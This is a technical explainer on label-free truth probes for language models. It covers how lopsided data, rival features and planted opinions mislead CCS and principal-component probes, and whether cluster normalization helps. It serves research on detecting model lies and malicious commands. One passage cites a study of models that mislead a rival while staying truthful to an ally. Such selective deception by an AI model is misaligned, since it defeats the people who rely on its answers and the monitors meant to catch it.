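When more than about 81% of the correct answers are yes, the probe is less accurate than always answering "yes". At 90%, almost all its errors are "no" answers to questions whose correct answer is yes, because those questions score only 0.4 on average, which is small relative to the noise.

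Mean normalization is less strict than a quota because it fixes the average score but not the number of "yes" answers. Without noise, every yes-question would still score slightly above zero and the probe would make no mistakes. With this much noise, however, the probe answers "yes" to at most about 63% of questions when the yes-share is at least one half, so the effect is close to that of an equal quota. Halving the noise would raise its accuracy at 90/10 from 69% to 81%, which is still below the 90% that comes from always answering "yes".

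The reverse happens when "yes" is rare. If 1% of questions have the answer "yes", the probe flags about 49% of all questions as "yes", close to the 50% that an equal quota would require.

Normalization moves all the scores along v by the same amount, so the ranking of the questions doesn't change and the AUROC stays at 0.998 for any yes-share between 0 and 100%. At a 90/10 split, moving the threshold to −1.6, halfway between the two groups, restores 97.7% accuracy. Choosing the threshold so that 90% of the answers are "yes" gives 98.8%, but this requires knowing the yes-share. Using the halfway point requires some way to locate the groups. Their centers are four standard deviations apart, so a plot of the scores might show both, but with 600 questions and a yes-share of 99%, the smaller group would have about six questions.

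A probe's accuracy also depends on which dataset's averages the researchers subtract. Burns and colleagues normalize each dataset separately when they train a probe on one and test it on another, so a probe trained on balanced questions still drops to 69% on a 90/10 test set. If it kept the averages from its training set, it would score 97.7%, provided the words "yes" and "no" affect the activations equally in both sets. Keeping the training averages doesn't help when the training set is lopsided. A probe with averages from a 90/10 set would get 82.8% of a balanced test set right, because it would answer "no" to about a third of the yes-questions.

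### When another feature varies more than truth

The analysis so far has assumed that the direction is known, but training has to find it, and both methods favor directions with high variance. As the share of yes answers moves away from one half, the variance along v shrinks, while the variance along a feature that splits the questions evenly stays the same.

Suppose half the questions mention a number, and the activations represent "yes" and "no" a little differently after those questions. This creates a rival direction along which the pair differences also fall into two groups. The third column of the table shows how strong the rival must be, as a fraction of the strength of truth, to have the same variance. Any stronger rival becomes the top principal component. The last column shows the CCS loss, ignoring noise, of a probe that points along v with weights of length 1.

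| Yes-share | Variance along truth | Rival strength that matches it | CCS loss along truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.072 |
| 75% | 3.00 | 0.87 | 0.115 |
| 90% | 1.44 | 0.60 | 0.184 |
| 95% | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.215 |
| 99% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.243 |

At 99/1, a feature only a fifth as strong as truth is enough to replace it. The CCS loss along the truth direction is then almost 0.25, which is what a probe gets by assigning one half to everything. CCS may switch to the competing feature sooner than the principal-component probe does. At 90/10, a competing feature of strength 0.6 has the same variance as truth but a CCS loss of only 0.126. The variance of truth comes mostly from the few no-questions, which lie far from zero, and more certainty about those barely lowers the loss.

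Changing the threshold can't fix this failure. If the rival is unrelated to the answers, the probe ranks questions no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5, and no threshold can be expected to beat always giving the more common answer. The loss doesn't reveal the failure, because the rival has a lower loss. When the two variances are close, training on a limited sample can also find a direction that mixes both, and a new threshold then fixes only part of the error.

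Truth can have less variance than another feature even when nobody has made the data lopsided on purpose. Schouten and Bloem looked at the first five principal components of pair differences in Meta's language model Llama-2-7b, using activations at the period that ends each statement. For statements about which country a city is in, the top component was 51% accurate and the second was 97% accurate. For Amazon reviews, they were 53% and 92% accurate. For number comparisons, the fourth component was the one that worked, with 94% accuracy. CCS did much better than the top component on all three, with median accuracies of 92% to 98%. The consistency loss may help here, since it penalizes a high-variance direction if the two statements of a pair don't fall on opposite sides of zero. However, the competing number-based feature in the example does put them on opposite sides.

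### Where the simple model breaks down

The model gives every true statement the same shift along v. In a real network, the shift is probably larger when the network is more confident that the statement is true. Suppose its size averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance along v is then 16π(1 − π) + 1, so it no longer falls to zero when every answer is "yes". It keeps 20% of its balanced value because the network represents some answers more strongly than others. A probe could still find the truth direction from these differences and then rank true and false statements in a mixed test set.

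Varying strength may be one reason that probes sometimes still work when trained on one-sided data. Canavan and colleagues expected normalization to remove the truth signal from such data, yet probes trained only on incorrect mathematical solutions did about as well as those trained on balanced sets. Training only on correct solutions did hurt the probes, however, and varying strength alone wouldn't explain that.

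## Experiments with truth probes trained on lopsided data

In the simple model, CCS and the principal-component probe get worse as the share of yes answers moves away from one half, and they have no signal to find when every question has the same answer. Researchers have tested this with deliberately lopsided training sets. Real probes performed better than the model predicts on some datasets and badly on others.

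### Removing answers from the original datasets

In *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, Angsten and Hays used some of the same models and balanced datasets as Burns and colleagues. They removed questions with one of the two answers until each dataset had the label ratio they wanted, then trained CCS and measured accuracy and AUROC.

On IMDB, a set of positive and negative film reviews, both measures fell considerably once the split reached 20/80. On RTE, a dataset for judging whether one passage implies another, the decline was smaller and became considerable at about 10/90. Angsten and Hays found CCS surprisingly robust on some datasets, but concluded that it needs improvement before anyone relies on it without labels on heavily lopsided data.

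The fall in AUROC matters more than the fall in accuracy, because in the simple model a misplaced threshold lowers accuracy but leaves AUROC unchanged. The lower AUROC on IMDB therefore suggests that the probes had also found a worse direction, and that moving the threshold would not have recovered all of the lost accuracy.

Angsten and Hays also drew a case in which the direction is right but some answers are still wrong. A third of the questions have the answer "yes", and normalization flips one pair, which lowers accuracy to 66.7%. The same thing happens to three questions whose correct answers are "yes", "no" and "no" and whose pair differences along the truth direction are 2, −0.5 and −3.5. Subtracting their average, −0.67, gives 2.67, 0.17 and −2.83, which changes the middle answer to "yes". Without noise, the simple model never flips a pair because it represents every statement equally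 strongly. When strengths vary, the weakly represented statements flip first.

Removing questions also shrinks the training set, but this probably explains little of the decline, because Burns and colleagues found that a probe often needs few examples to find the truth direction. If Angsten and Hays started from 600 balanced training questions, the usual number in the original experiments, a 10/90 split would leave about 333.

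The decline on RTE may be milder only because accuracy there was lower to begin with. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS from 30 random starting points on Llama-2-7b. Its median accuracy on RTE was 50% or 57%, depending on which token the probe read, compared with 87% or 88% on IMDB. Those results come from balanced labels and a different model, so they are only weak evidence about the models that Angsten and Hays used.

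### Training on only correct or only incorrect solutions

Canavan and colleagues varied the yes-share of the training set, here the proportion of correct solutions, from 0% to 100%. They used language-model solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, keeping one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. For each solution, Llama 3.1 8B read a claim that ended once with a positive word and once with a negative one, as in other contrast pairs. They used AUROC to measure how well a probe scored correct solutions above incorrect ones.

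In a post about the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues explain why they expected one-sided training sets to be a serious problem. If every solution is incorrect, all the "yes" statements are false and all the "no" statements are true, so separating true from false is the same task as separating "no" from "yes". Normalization gives these two groups the same average activation, so any linear probe gives them the same average score. Under a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy usually used to train classifiers, a group's average loss is never lower than the loss at its average score. A linear probe therefore cannot get a lower loss than it would by giving every statement the same score, so it cannot learn to separate the groups by minimizing a convex loss.

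The results only partly matched this argument. CCS and principal-component probes did significantly worse when trained only on correct solutions than when trained on balanced data, as expected. But when trained only on incorrect solutions, they did as well as those trained on balanced data or better, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising.

The argument about convex losses bounds the loss on the training set, not the accuracy. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* points out that a classifier can sometimes exceed 50% accuracy after the averages have been made equal, because a few outliers can move an average a long way. If nine "yes" statements score 0.1 and one scores −0.9, their average is zero, but nine of the ten score above zero. The argument also does not directly apply to CCS, which does not minimize a convex loss. Most importantly, a direction that can't separate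 the two groups in a one-sided training set may still rank correct solutions above incorrect ones in a mixed test set.

For that to happen, training has to find the truth direction without any contrast between correct and incorrect solutions. Varying strength could make this possible because it keeps some variance along that direction even in a one-sided set. Some errors are glaring and others are subtle arithmetic slips, so the activations may move far along the truth direction for one incorrect solution and only slightly for another. This is an inference that Canavan and colleagues did not test.

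The same idea could explain why correct solutions were less useful, if the model represents them more uniformly. The table gives the variance of the pair differences along the truth direction under three assumptions, all with an average strength of 1. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the strength has a standard deviation of 0.75 for incorrect solutions and 0.25 for correct ones.

| Correct solutions in the training set | All equally strong | Strength varies equally (standard deviation 0.5) | Strength varies more for incorrect solutions |
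|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 1.44 | 2.44 | 3.49 |
| 50% | 4.00 | 5.00 | 5.25 |
| 90% | 1.44 | 2.44 | 1.89 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

In the last column, a set of only incorrect solutions keeps 43% of the balanced variance, and a set of only correct solutions keeps 5%. A rival feature that splits the questions evenly would need a strength above 0.75 to outweigh truth in the incorrect set, but only above 0.25 in the correct set. The remaining variance would draw CCS as well as the principal-component probe, because CCS's confidence loss favors high-variance directions.

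A researcher could easily test the explanation with labels by fitting a truth direction on mixed solutions and measuring how widely the pair differences spread along it, separately for correct and incorrect solutions. If the spreads were equal, the explanation would fail. It also doesn't account for probes that did better on incorrect solutions than on balanced data, since the balanced set has the most variance along truth in every column. Those probes may have done better because rival features vary less among incorrect solutions, or because of differences between training runs. CCS can be sensitive to its starting point. Schouten and Bloem ran it 30 times on SNLI, a balanced dataset, and got accuracies from 49% to 90% when they read the answer token.

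### Safe and malicious command sequences

The second experiment is closer to a search for rare misbehavior. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on command sequences of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe, and tested whether the probes ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. They used the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

When 99% or 100% of the command sequences were safe, only one method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It was a probe trained with labels on a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger, and then applied to the command sequences. The ratio of safe to malicious sequences can't affect this probe, because none of them are in its training set. It reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one, where CCS reached 0.75 on balanced command sequences.

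It is hard to tell how much of the failure at 99% came from the lopsided ratio. Canavan and colleagues report in their post that label-free methods were already weak when half the sequences were safe, and often did worse when the training set became lopsided. They attribute the weakness on balanced data to prominent features other than truth, such as length.

This fits the simple model's account of a rival feature, since a lopsided ratio would shrink the variance along truth but not along length. The mathematics solutions may have had no comparably strong rival, which would explain why probes tolerated one-sided training there. Canavan and colleagues didn't directly test a lopsided ratio together with a rival feature. They varied the ratio only in mathematics problems without distracting features, and added those features in a separate experiment, where they also tried cluster normalization.

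Schouten and Bloem give an example of a feature other than truth dominating even on a balanced dataset. The dataset, COPA, asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of another. The two statements in each pair differed most along a direction that tracked whether the event was pleasant or unpleasant. The second-strongest direction predicted the correct answers with 70% accuracy.

Lopsided data do much less harm when labels identify the rare class. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on labeled data to detect spam emails and dishonest answers. They combined one to ten positive examples with either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). Averaged over the five best kinds of probe, AUROC was higher with the lopsided sets, by 0.045 for spam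 and 0.055 for dishonesty.

The gain nearly disappeared with 50 to 150 positive examples. Spam is also a simple concept for a modern language model, as Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge. Still, the result helps explain why lopsided data is a problem for label-free probes. Their linear probes weighted the two classes equally in the loss, which requires labels. A label-free probe has to rely on the variance that the few positive examples create, which is very small when they make up 1% of the data.

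### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Canavan and colleagues report AUROC for these experiments, so their results don't show how many solutions a probe would have classified as correct. The simple model shows how much the two can differ. The table covers a probe that was trained only on questions whose answer is "no" and points exactly along the truth direction, with the usual noise. It gives the probe's performance on two test sets, normalized with either the test set's own averages or the training averages.

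| Test set | Averages subtracted | AUROC | Accuracy | Share answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% yes | Test set's own | 0.998 | 97.7% | 50% |
| 50% yes | Training set's | 0.998 | 75.0% | 75% |
| 1% yes | Test set's own | 0.998 | 52.1% | 49% |
| 1% yes | Training set's | 0.998 | 50.5% | 50.5% |

All four rows have the same near-perfect AUROC. But in the last two, which resemble a search for rare misbehavior, the probe answers "yes" to about half of the questions when the correct answer is "yes" for only 1%. Measuring accuracy on a balanced test set with its own averages would not reveal this problem either. The test set should have the same class ratio as the data the probe will be used on, and the result should be reported beside the accuracy of always answering "no", which is 99% here.

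Angsten and Hays reported accuracy as well as AUROC, so their results can be used to assess both the probe's direction and its threshold. AUROC alone, plotted against imbalance, can't distinguish a probe that needs only a new threshold from one that works as it is.

A user can choose a stricter threshold after training, but AUROC is still a poor guide to performance on rare cases. The next table converts three AUROC values from the command-sequence experiment into results at a threshold that flags 1% of safe sequences. The conversion assumes that the scores of safe and malicious sequences follow bell curves of equal width, and that 1% of sequences are malicious.

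| AUROC | Malicious sequences caught | Flagged sequences that are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 4% | 4% |
| 0.75 | 8% | 8% |
| 0.87 | 23% | 19% |

At this threshold, the best result in the experiment would therefore mean missing about three-quarters of the malicious sequences, and four of every five alerts would be false. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so measuring these rates directly would be better than relying on this conversion.

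Tyagi and Heimersheim reported both AUROC and recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, where recall is the share of positives that a probe catches. The two measures sometimes disagreed. When they tested their email probes on text messages, the lopsided training sets with one to ten positives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031 compared with the balanced set. The balanced set would therefore have been better for a user who needs few false alarms.

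### Choosing the sign with the answers in hand

Like Burns and colleagues, Canavan and colleagues used labels to decide which end of a probe's direction means "true", choosing the sign that gave the higher AUROC. This practice is common. EleutherAI describes using training labels to orient its principal-component probe, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, uses them to orient CCS scores.

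Choosing the sign this way means a probe can never score below 50% accuracy or 0.5 AUROC. It also raises the scores of untrained directions. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) included probes with random weights in a comparison across four sets of activations and five datasets. CCS averaged 71.1% accuracy and the random probes 63.9%. On GPT-Neo, the random probes did slightly better than CCS, at 56.0% against 55.1%.

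A random direction is equally likely to point toward "true" or "false", so random probes would average about 50% without sign correction. A label-free probe should therefore be compared with random probes whose signs are corrected in the same way, and Canavan and colleagues include this baseline. An AUROC of 0.65 may look like a partial success against a baseline of 0.5, but it might be no better than a sign-corrected random direction.

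*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines models that answer an ally truthfully and mislead a rival. In conversations with the ally, the model's answer always matches the truth, so a probe trained on those conversations with labels can't distinguish the two. On conversations with the rival, where the answer was the opposite of the truth, the probe's AUROC was 0.006, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. Choosing the better sign would have raised the AUROC to 0.994 and hidden the reversal.

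A probe trained on a mixture of both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the activations did contain information about truth. Probes fitted in the same way to two other models scored 0.815 and 0.969 without any correction, so the reversal wasn't inevitable. Nobody could have predicted the outcome from the training data alone.

One-sided training has a similar weakness. If a probe is trained only on incorrect solutions, and the inference about varying strength is right, its direction runs from weakly false to strongly false. The training set gives no way to tell which end a correct solution would fall on. Canavan and colleagues needed labels to orient even their supervised probes when the training set contained only one class.

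The easy-task probe is an exception, because labels from number comparisons had already fixed its sign. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 on command sequences without using labels from that task to choose the sign. The label-free methods scored lower, even though their signs were chosen with command-sequence labels.

Researchers can also determine a probe's sign without labels. Bashkansky et al. (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, use conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised, as Burns and colleagues had suggested. The check takes two statements on opposite sides of the probe and assumes that one is true and the other false. This assumption fails on a one-sided set, where both may be false, so the check would need a separate set of questions with mixed answers. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) instead proposes a pretraining step that breaks the symmetry between the two signs,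 reducing or removing the need for labels.

A stricter experiment would fix the sign by one of these methods before looking at the test labels, and then report any AUROC below 0.5 uncorrected. Averaging over several training runs would show how often the sign comes out wrong. This matters most for the incorrect-only result, because a probe that scores 0.9 in half of the runs and 0.1 in the other half would score 0.9 in every run after correction, but would be useless to someone without labels.

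The probe's own outputs are unlikely to reveal the problem. Fry and colleagues compared CCS on the encoder and decoder of the same language model, using yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset. The encoder probe gave much more confident probabilities, but its accuracy was 52.3%. The decoder probe was right 97.8% of the time, even though most of its probabilities were close to one half.

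## Normalizing within clusters of similar prompts

A truth probe can fail on perfectly balanced data if some other feature varies more than truth does. Farquhar and colleagues showed how easily this happens by planting such features in the prompts. Laurito and colleagues responded with cluster normalization, which applies mean normalization separately to each group of similar contrast pairs. It removes some planted features, but it assumes that half the answers in every group are yes.

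### Probes that follow a planted word

Farquhar and colleagues used IMDB film reviews and a prompt that asks whether the review is positive or negative. They ended a random half of the prompts with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". Both completions of a contrast pair got the same word, so it did not indicate which completion was true. They read the activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind.

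The label-free probes classified the reviews well on the ordinary prompts, but their accuracy fell to chance (50%) with the extra words. The principal-component probe and k-means with two clusters separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts instead. Many CCS probes separated the two words perfectly while others did not, although they differed only in their random starting weights.

The second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, an opinion the researchers had chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly on the review itself.

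The planted feature did not always mislead the probes. On DBpedia, a set of passages to sort by topic, the correct answer accounted for more of the variation in Chinchilla's activations than the extra word did, and the principal-component probe did well. The effect was also weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. Alice's opinion misled the probes there only after several repetitions.

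Some datasets already contain such features. Canavan and colleagues tested probes on LIAR, a collection of political statements with labels for factual correctness and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched its political leaning better than its factual correctness. Only ensembles built from many principal components avoided this.

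### Why a shared word survives global normalization

The effect of the extra word does not cancel, even though the word appears in both completions of a pair. Laurito and colleagues attribute the failure to the mechanism already described for questions that mention a number, in which a shared feature changes how the model represents the completion.

Suppose that along some direction, the "positive" and "negative" completions differ by 10 in prompts that end in "Banana" and by 6 in prompts that end in "Shed". Mean normalization over the whole dataset (global normalization) subtracts the average difference of 8, which leaves +2 for every "Banana" pair and −2 for every "Shed" pair. In the simple model of the earlier sections, truth also leaves differences with opposite signs for yes-questions and no-questions, so a probe can follow either truth or the final word.

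The leftover feature depends on both whether the completion is "positive" and whether the prompt ends in "Banana", and it changes sign when either one changes. Researchers discussing the post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* disagreed about why language models represent such combinations of features. One suggestion was interference, in which a model computes one feature slightly differently when another is present. Another was that early layers compute many combinations in case they are useful to later layers.

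These combinations are usually weaker than the features they combine. One researcher in the discussion trained probes on two features, the sentiment of a product review and whether the prompt mentioned Alice. The probes exceeded 90% accuracy on each feature but reached at most 75% on the combination. Global normalization can still make a weak combination matter because it removes the strongest difference between the completions, and a probe may then find the combination instead of truth.

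### The procedure

Cluster normalization removes the leftover feature by subtracting 10 from the "Banana" pairs and 6 from the "Shed" pairs. Nobody has to know that these two groups exist, because a clustering algorithm looks for them:

1. Run the language model on both completions of every contrast pair and record the activations at the last token.
2. Average the two activations of each pair, which gives one point per question.
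3. Group these points with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, and require at least five points in each cluster.
4. Within each cluster, subtract the average "yes" activation from every "yes" activation and divide each dimension by its standard deviation in that cluster. Do the same for the "no" activations.
5. Fit one probe, either CCS or the principal component, to the normalized pairs from all the clusters.
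6. Test the probe on new pairs with global normalization.

HDBSCAN finds dense regions of points. It tries many distance thresholds and keeps the grouping that is most stable across them. Unlike k-means, it does not need the number of clusters in advance. On PyPI's *HDBSCAN* page, its developers describe the minimum cluster size as the main setting.

Laurito and colleagues use global normalization in the last step because a probe should also work on questions outside the training clusters. This makes the test stricter too, since the planted feature is still present in the test activations and a probe passes only if its direction is insensitive to that feature.

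### Why averaging should hide the answer

If the clusters separated yes-questions from no-questions, normalizing within them would remove the truth signal. Clustering on the average of each pair's two completions is meant to prevent this. In the simple model, one statement in each pair is at +1 along the truth direction and the other is at −1, so every pair averages to zero and clustering can't separate yes-questions from no-questions.

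This still works if the model represents true statements more strongly than false ones. For example, if true statements are at +1 and false ones are at −0.6, both kinds of pair average 0.2.

The average keeps everything that the two completions share, including the question. A film review is positive or negative whichever word follows it. If the model represents the review's sentiment the same way in both completions, the sentiment remains in the average, and the clusters could divide the reviews by their correct answer. Every cluster would then contain only reviews with the same correct answer, and subtracting its average would remove the average truth signal.

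Laurito and colleagues list a version of this as a possible limitation. Their method assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about knowledge, which they say seems to hold in practice but may need more investigation. On ordinary film reviews, their probes tended to do slightly better with cluster normalization than with global normalization, which is reassuring.

### Results with planted features

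Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues on Mistral-7B, reading activations about three-quarters of the way through the network. They fitted 50 probes per setting, training on 70% of the data and testing on 30%. The table gives the average accuracy on the correct answers. The last column shows logistic regression trained on labels, which serves as a ceiling.

| Planted feature | Probe | Global normalization | Cluster normalization | Trained on labels |
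|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random word | Principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | Principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

With random words, cluster normalization raised both probes from near chance to a useful accuracy, though still 13 to 17 points below the ceiling. A plot of the principal components suggests that accuracy improved because the top component, which separated the two extra words under global normalization, separated positive reviews from negative ones under cluster normalization.

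The results for Alice's opinion are harder to interpret. CCS gained 21 points, but the principal-component probe gained one. Both probes used the same normalized activations, so if the clusters captured Alice's opinion well enough to help CCS, something else probably limited the principal-component probe. Laurito and colleagues also found that only a few of the CCS probes under global normalization tracked Alice's opinion. Most of the others were near chance on the reviews, so her sentence seems to have disrupted them in some other way.

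The other five models they tested were Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B, Phi-2, Phi-3 and Pythia-6.9B. Cluster normalization usually helped with random words, but less with Alice's opinion. In Phi-2, it made the probes worse on the opinion task, and Laurito and colleagues suggest that Phi-2 may be a less capable model. Across models, global normalization also did better on the opinion task than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, so cluster normalization had less room to improve the results.

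### One balance assumption for every cluster

In these experiments, the researchers chose the extra word or the opinion at random, so about half the reviews in each group were positive. This is the best case for cluster normalization, which needs an even split within every cluster, not only overall. The drawback of this stronger assumption, described below, is calculated from the simple model. Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Laurito and colleagues measured it.

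Suppose a dataset splits into two clusters of equal size, with 90% yes answers in one and 10% in the other. Global normalization does no harm here because exactly half of all the answers are yes. The pair differences along the truth direction are +2 and −2, with a variance of 4.

Cluster normalization subtracts each cluster's average difference, which is +1.6 in the first and −1.6 in the second. The first cluster then looks like the single 90/10 dataset discussed earlier, and the second is its mirror image. The variance is 1.44 in both clusters, or 36% of what global normalization keeps. The other 64% came from the difference between the two cluster averages, which was entirely due to truth.

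With yes-shares of 70% and 30%, the loss is 16%, but with 99% and 1% it is 96%. When the loss is that large, the probe can find a weaker feature instead of truth, as it can in a single lopsided dataset. The weaker feature must split the questions evenly within each cluster, because normalizing within clusters removes any feature that only separates the clusters.

An informative distraction would produce this situation. Suppose Alice is right 90% of the time, whether she calls a review positive or negative. If the clusters follow her opinion, 90% of the reviews in one cluster are positive, compared with 10% in the other. Cluster normalization then removes her opinion and most of the variance along truth with it. Under global normalization, a probe that repeated her opinion would be 90% accurate. Cluster normalization therefore does the most harm when the feature it removes is a good predictor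 of the answer.

Topics can have the same effect as opinions. In a search for malicious command sequences, those that download files might form one cluster and those that edit text another. If most malicious sequences download files, the clusters will have very different yes-shares.

The damage is to the direction the probe learns in training. Testing uses global normalization, so if the probe still learned the truth direction, its threshold would be in the right place on a balanced test set.

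Step 4 also divides by the cluster's standard deviation, but this probably restores very little of the lost variance. The truth direction is likely spread over many of the model's thousands of dimensions, and the standard deviation of each one mostly reflects other features. If truth were the only thing that varied in some dimension, a 90/10 cluster would have a standard deviation of 0.6 there, and dividing by it would bring the variance back from 1.44 to 4. In a cluster with only one answer, the variance due to truth is zero, so dividing cannot restore any of it.

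### Small clusters

Clusters can also be unbalanced by chance. If the population is balanced and clustering is unrelated to the answers, about 6% of five-question clusters (2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16) will contain only yes-questions or only no-questions. Subtracting the average removes the average truth signal from those clusters, leaving the variation between statements that the model represents more or less strongly.

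Clusters with four answers of one kind and one of the other also lose some of the signal. On average, normalizing within random clusters of n questions keeps 1 − 1/n of the variance along the truth direction that global normalization would keep. This factor doesn't depend on the overall share of yes answers, but the proportion of clusters whose questions all have the same answer does.

| Questions per cluster | Variance along truth lost on average | Single-answer clusters, 50% yes overall | 90% yes overall | 99% yes overall |
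|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 6% | 59% | 95% |
| 20 | 5% | below 0.001% | 12% | 82% |
| 100 | 1% | about 0% | 0.003% | 37% |

Chance therefore causes little loss once clusters hold 20 or more questions. The 64% loss in the earlier example comes from clusters that are related to the answers, and larger clusters do not reduce it. Laurito and colleagues set a minimum cluster size of five, but the clusters in their experiments may have been much larger.

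With a higher minimum cluster size, however, a distraction that affects only a few questions would no longer get its own cluster, and its effect would stay in the data.

When the answer to 99% of the questions is yes and each cluster has five prompts, most of the variance along truth that remains after cluster normalization comes from about one cluster in twenty. Global normalization already leaves very little variance along truth at that ratio, and cluster normalization makes this problem slightly worse.

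### Opinions that vary inside a cluster

Cluster normalization removes a feature that has the same value throughout a cluster. It can remove Alice's stated opinion, because prompts with the "positive" sentence and prompts with the "negative" sentence can form separate clusters. An opinion that changes from question to question varies within a cluster, so this normalization does not remove it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested such an opinion with prompts in which Alice sorts passages by topic. She dislikes capitalism, so she chooses wrongly whenever the right topic is "company". The final question didn't state her opinion, so the model had to infer it. On passages about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes in Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer. CCS performed relatively well on the other topics.

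Clustering should not help here, even if it perfectly separates companies from other topics. Among the company passages, the correct answer is sometimes the first option and sometimes the second, and the same is true of Alice's answer. Both average to zero across the cluster, so subtracting the cluster mean removes neither, and a probe can still learn either one.

Laurito and colleagues tried to repeat this experiment with Mistral-7B but could not reproduce the problem. Most CCS probes were accurate in every setting with global normalization, and the principal-component probe was 100% accurate on company passages even when Alice avoided them, so there was no failure for cluster normalization to fix. They think the most likely reason is that Mistral-7B is much smaller than Chinchilla and represents Alice's bias less prominently. Her bias did affect the model's own answers, which fell from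 96% to 39% correct on company passages, so the probes found the right answer even when the model's own answer was usually wrong.

The wording of an instruction can also affect a probe's accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues found that probes on TruthfulQA became more accurate when the prompt told the model to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. Since the facts don't depend on this instruction, they argued that the probes were not simply reading what the model knows. Laurito and colleagues repeated the test on CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements that includes many common misconceptions, because they considered too many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous. In the "professor" version, the prompt also attributed the answers to a Professor Smith.

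| Probe and normalization | Plain prompt | Literal instruction | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS, global | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| CCS, cluster | 65% | 74% | 76% |
| Principal component, global | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Principal component, cluster | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Trained on labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Cluster normalization made no real difference. Every prompt in a version carries the same instruction, so the instruction does not divide the pairs into groups. Laurito and colleagues call it a critical limitation that their method does not distinguish what a model knows from what it represents a simulated character as knowing. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to last, because predicting text from the internet requires a model to represent the beliefs of many people.

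### A professor's opinion on mathematics problems

Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalization on a different planted opinion, using the mathematics problems and the Llama 3.1 8B model from their experiments with one-sided data. Each prompt paired a problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the contrast pair concerned the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. The prompt also gave a professor's numerical answer, which matched one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

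The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Cluster normalization did not appreciably improve either CCS or the principal-component probe over global normalization. Because the professor's choice was random, unequal yes-shares are unlikely to explain this, unless the clusters were very small.

More likely, the clusters did not follow the professor's opinion, although Canavan and colleagues did not test this. Alice's opinion was one of two fixed sentences, which can shift the activations of many prompts in the same way. The professor's number was different for each problem, and only comparing it with the two solutions shows which one it supports.

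Averaging may also have hidden the opinion. Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that their probes might have detected only whether the completion matched the word in Alice's sentence. Such a feature is positive for one completion and negative for the other, so it cancels in the average of the pair, just as truth does. The clustering algorithm can find the opinion only if it also produces a feature that both completions share. Alice's sentence apparently produced one in Mistral-7B, but the professor's number may not have in Llama.

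If so, the choice that keeps clustering from removing truth also keeps it from removing some distractions, and a user without labels cannot tell which ones. A strong shared trace helps only when it belongs to a distraction, because if it indicates the correct answer, as a review's sentiment might, clustering removes truth instead.

Canavan and colleagues ran cluster normalization only on these prompts, not on the political statements in LIAR or the lopsided sets of solutions and command sequences. Its behavior on lopsided data, where the assumption that every cluster is balanced matters most, is therefore still a prediction from the simple model. Canavan and colleagues don't expect the method to change their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they didn't cover every method and that some of their datasets are unrealistic.

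## Balance rules in training language models on weak or self-made labels

A probe leaves the language model unchanged, but researchers can also turn the whole model into a classifier by fine-tuning it (continuing its training) on true-or-false labels or by putting labelled examples in its prompt. When correct labels are unavailable, the labels come from a weaker model or from the model itself. These methods can collapse just as label-free probes do, and most of them include a balance rule, though it is sometimes easy to miss.

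### A threshold that calls half of each batch true

In work at OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imitated a future in which people supervise models that know more than they do. The first author also introduced CCS. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. The student usually became more accurate than its supervisor, but it also copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. To let it disagree, they added an auxiliary confidence loss:

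L = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h).

Here CE is the cross-entropy, f is the student's probability of "true", w is the supervisor's, and h is the student's hardened answer, which is 1 when f exceeds a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised median recovery across 22 language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. Recovery is 0% when the student only matches its supervisor's accuracy and 100% when it matches the accuracy it would reach if trained on correct labels.

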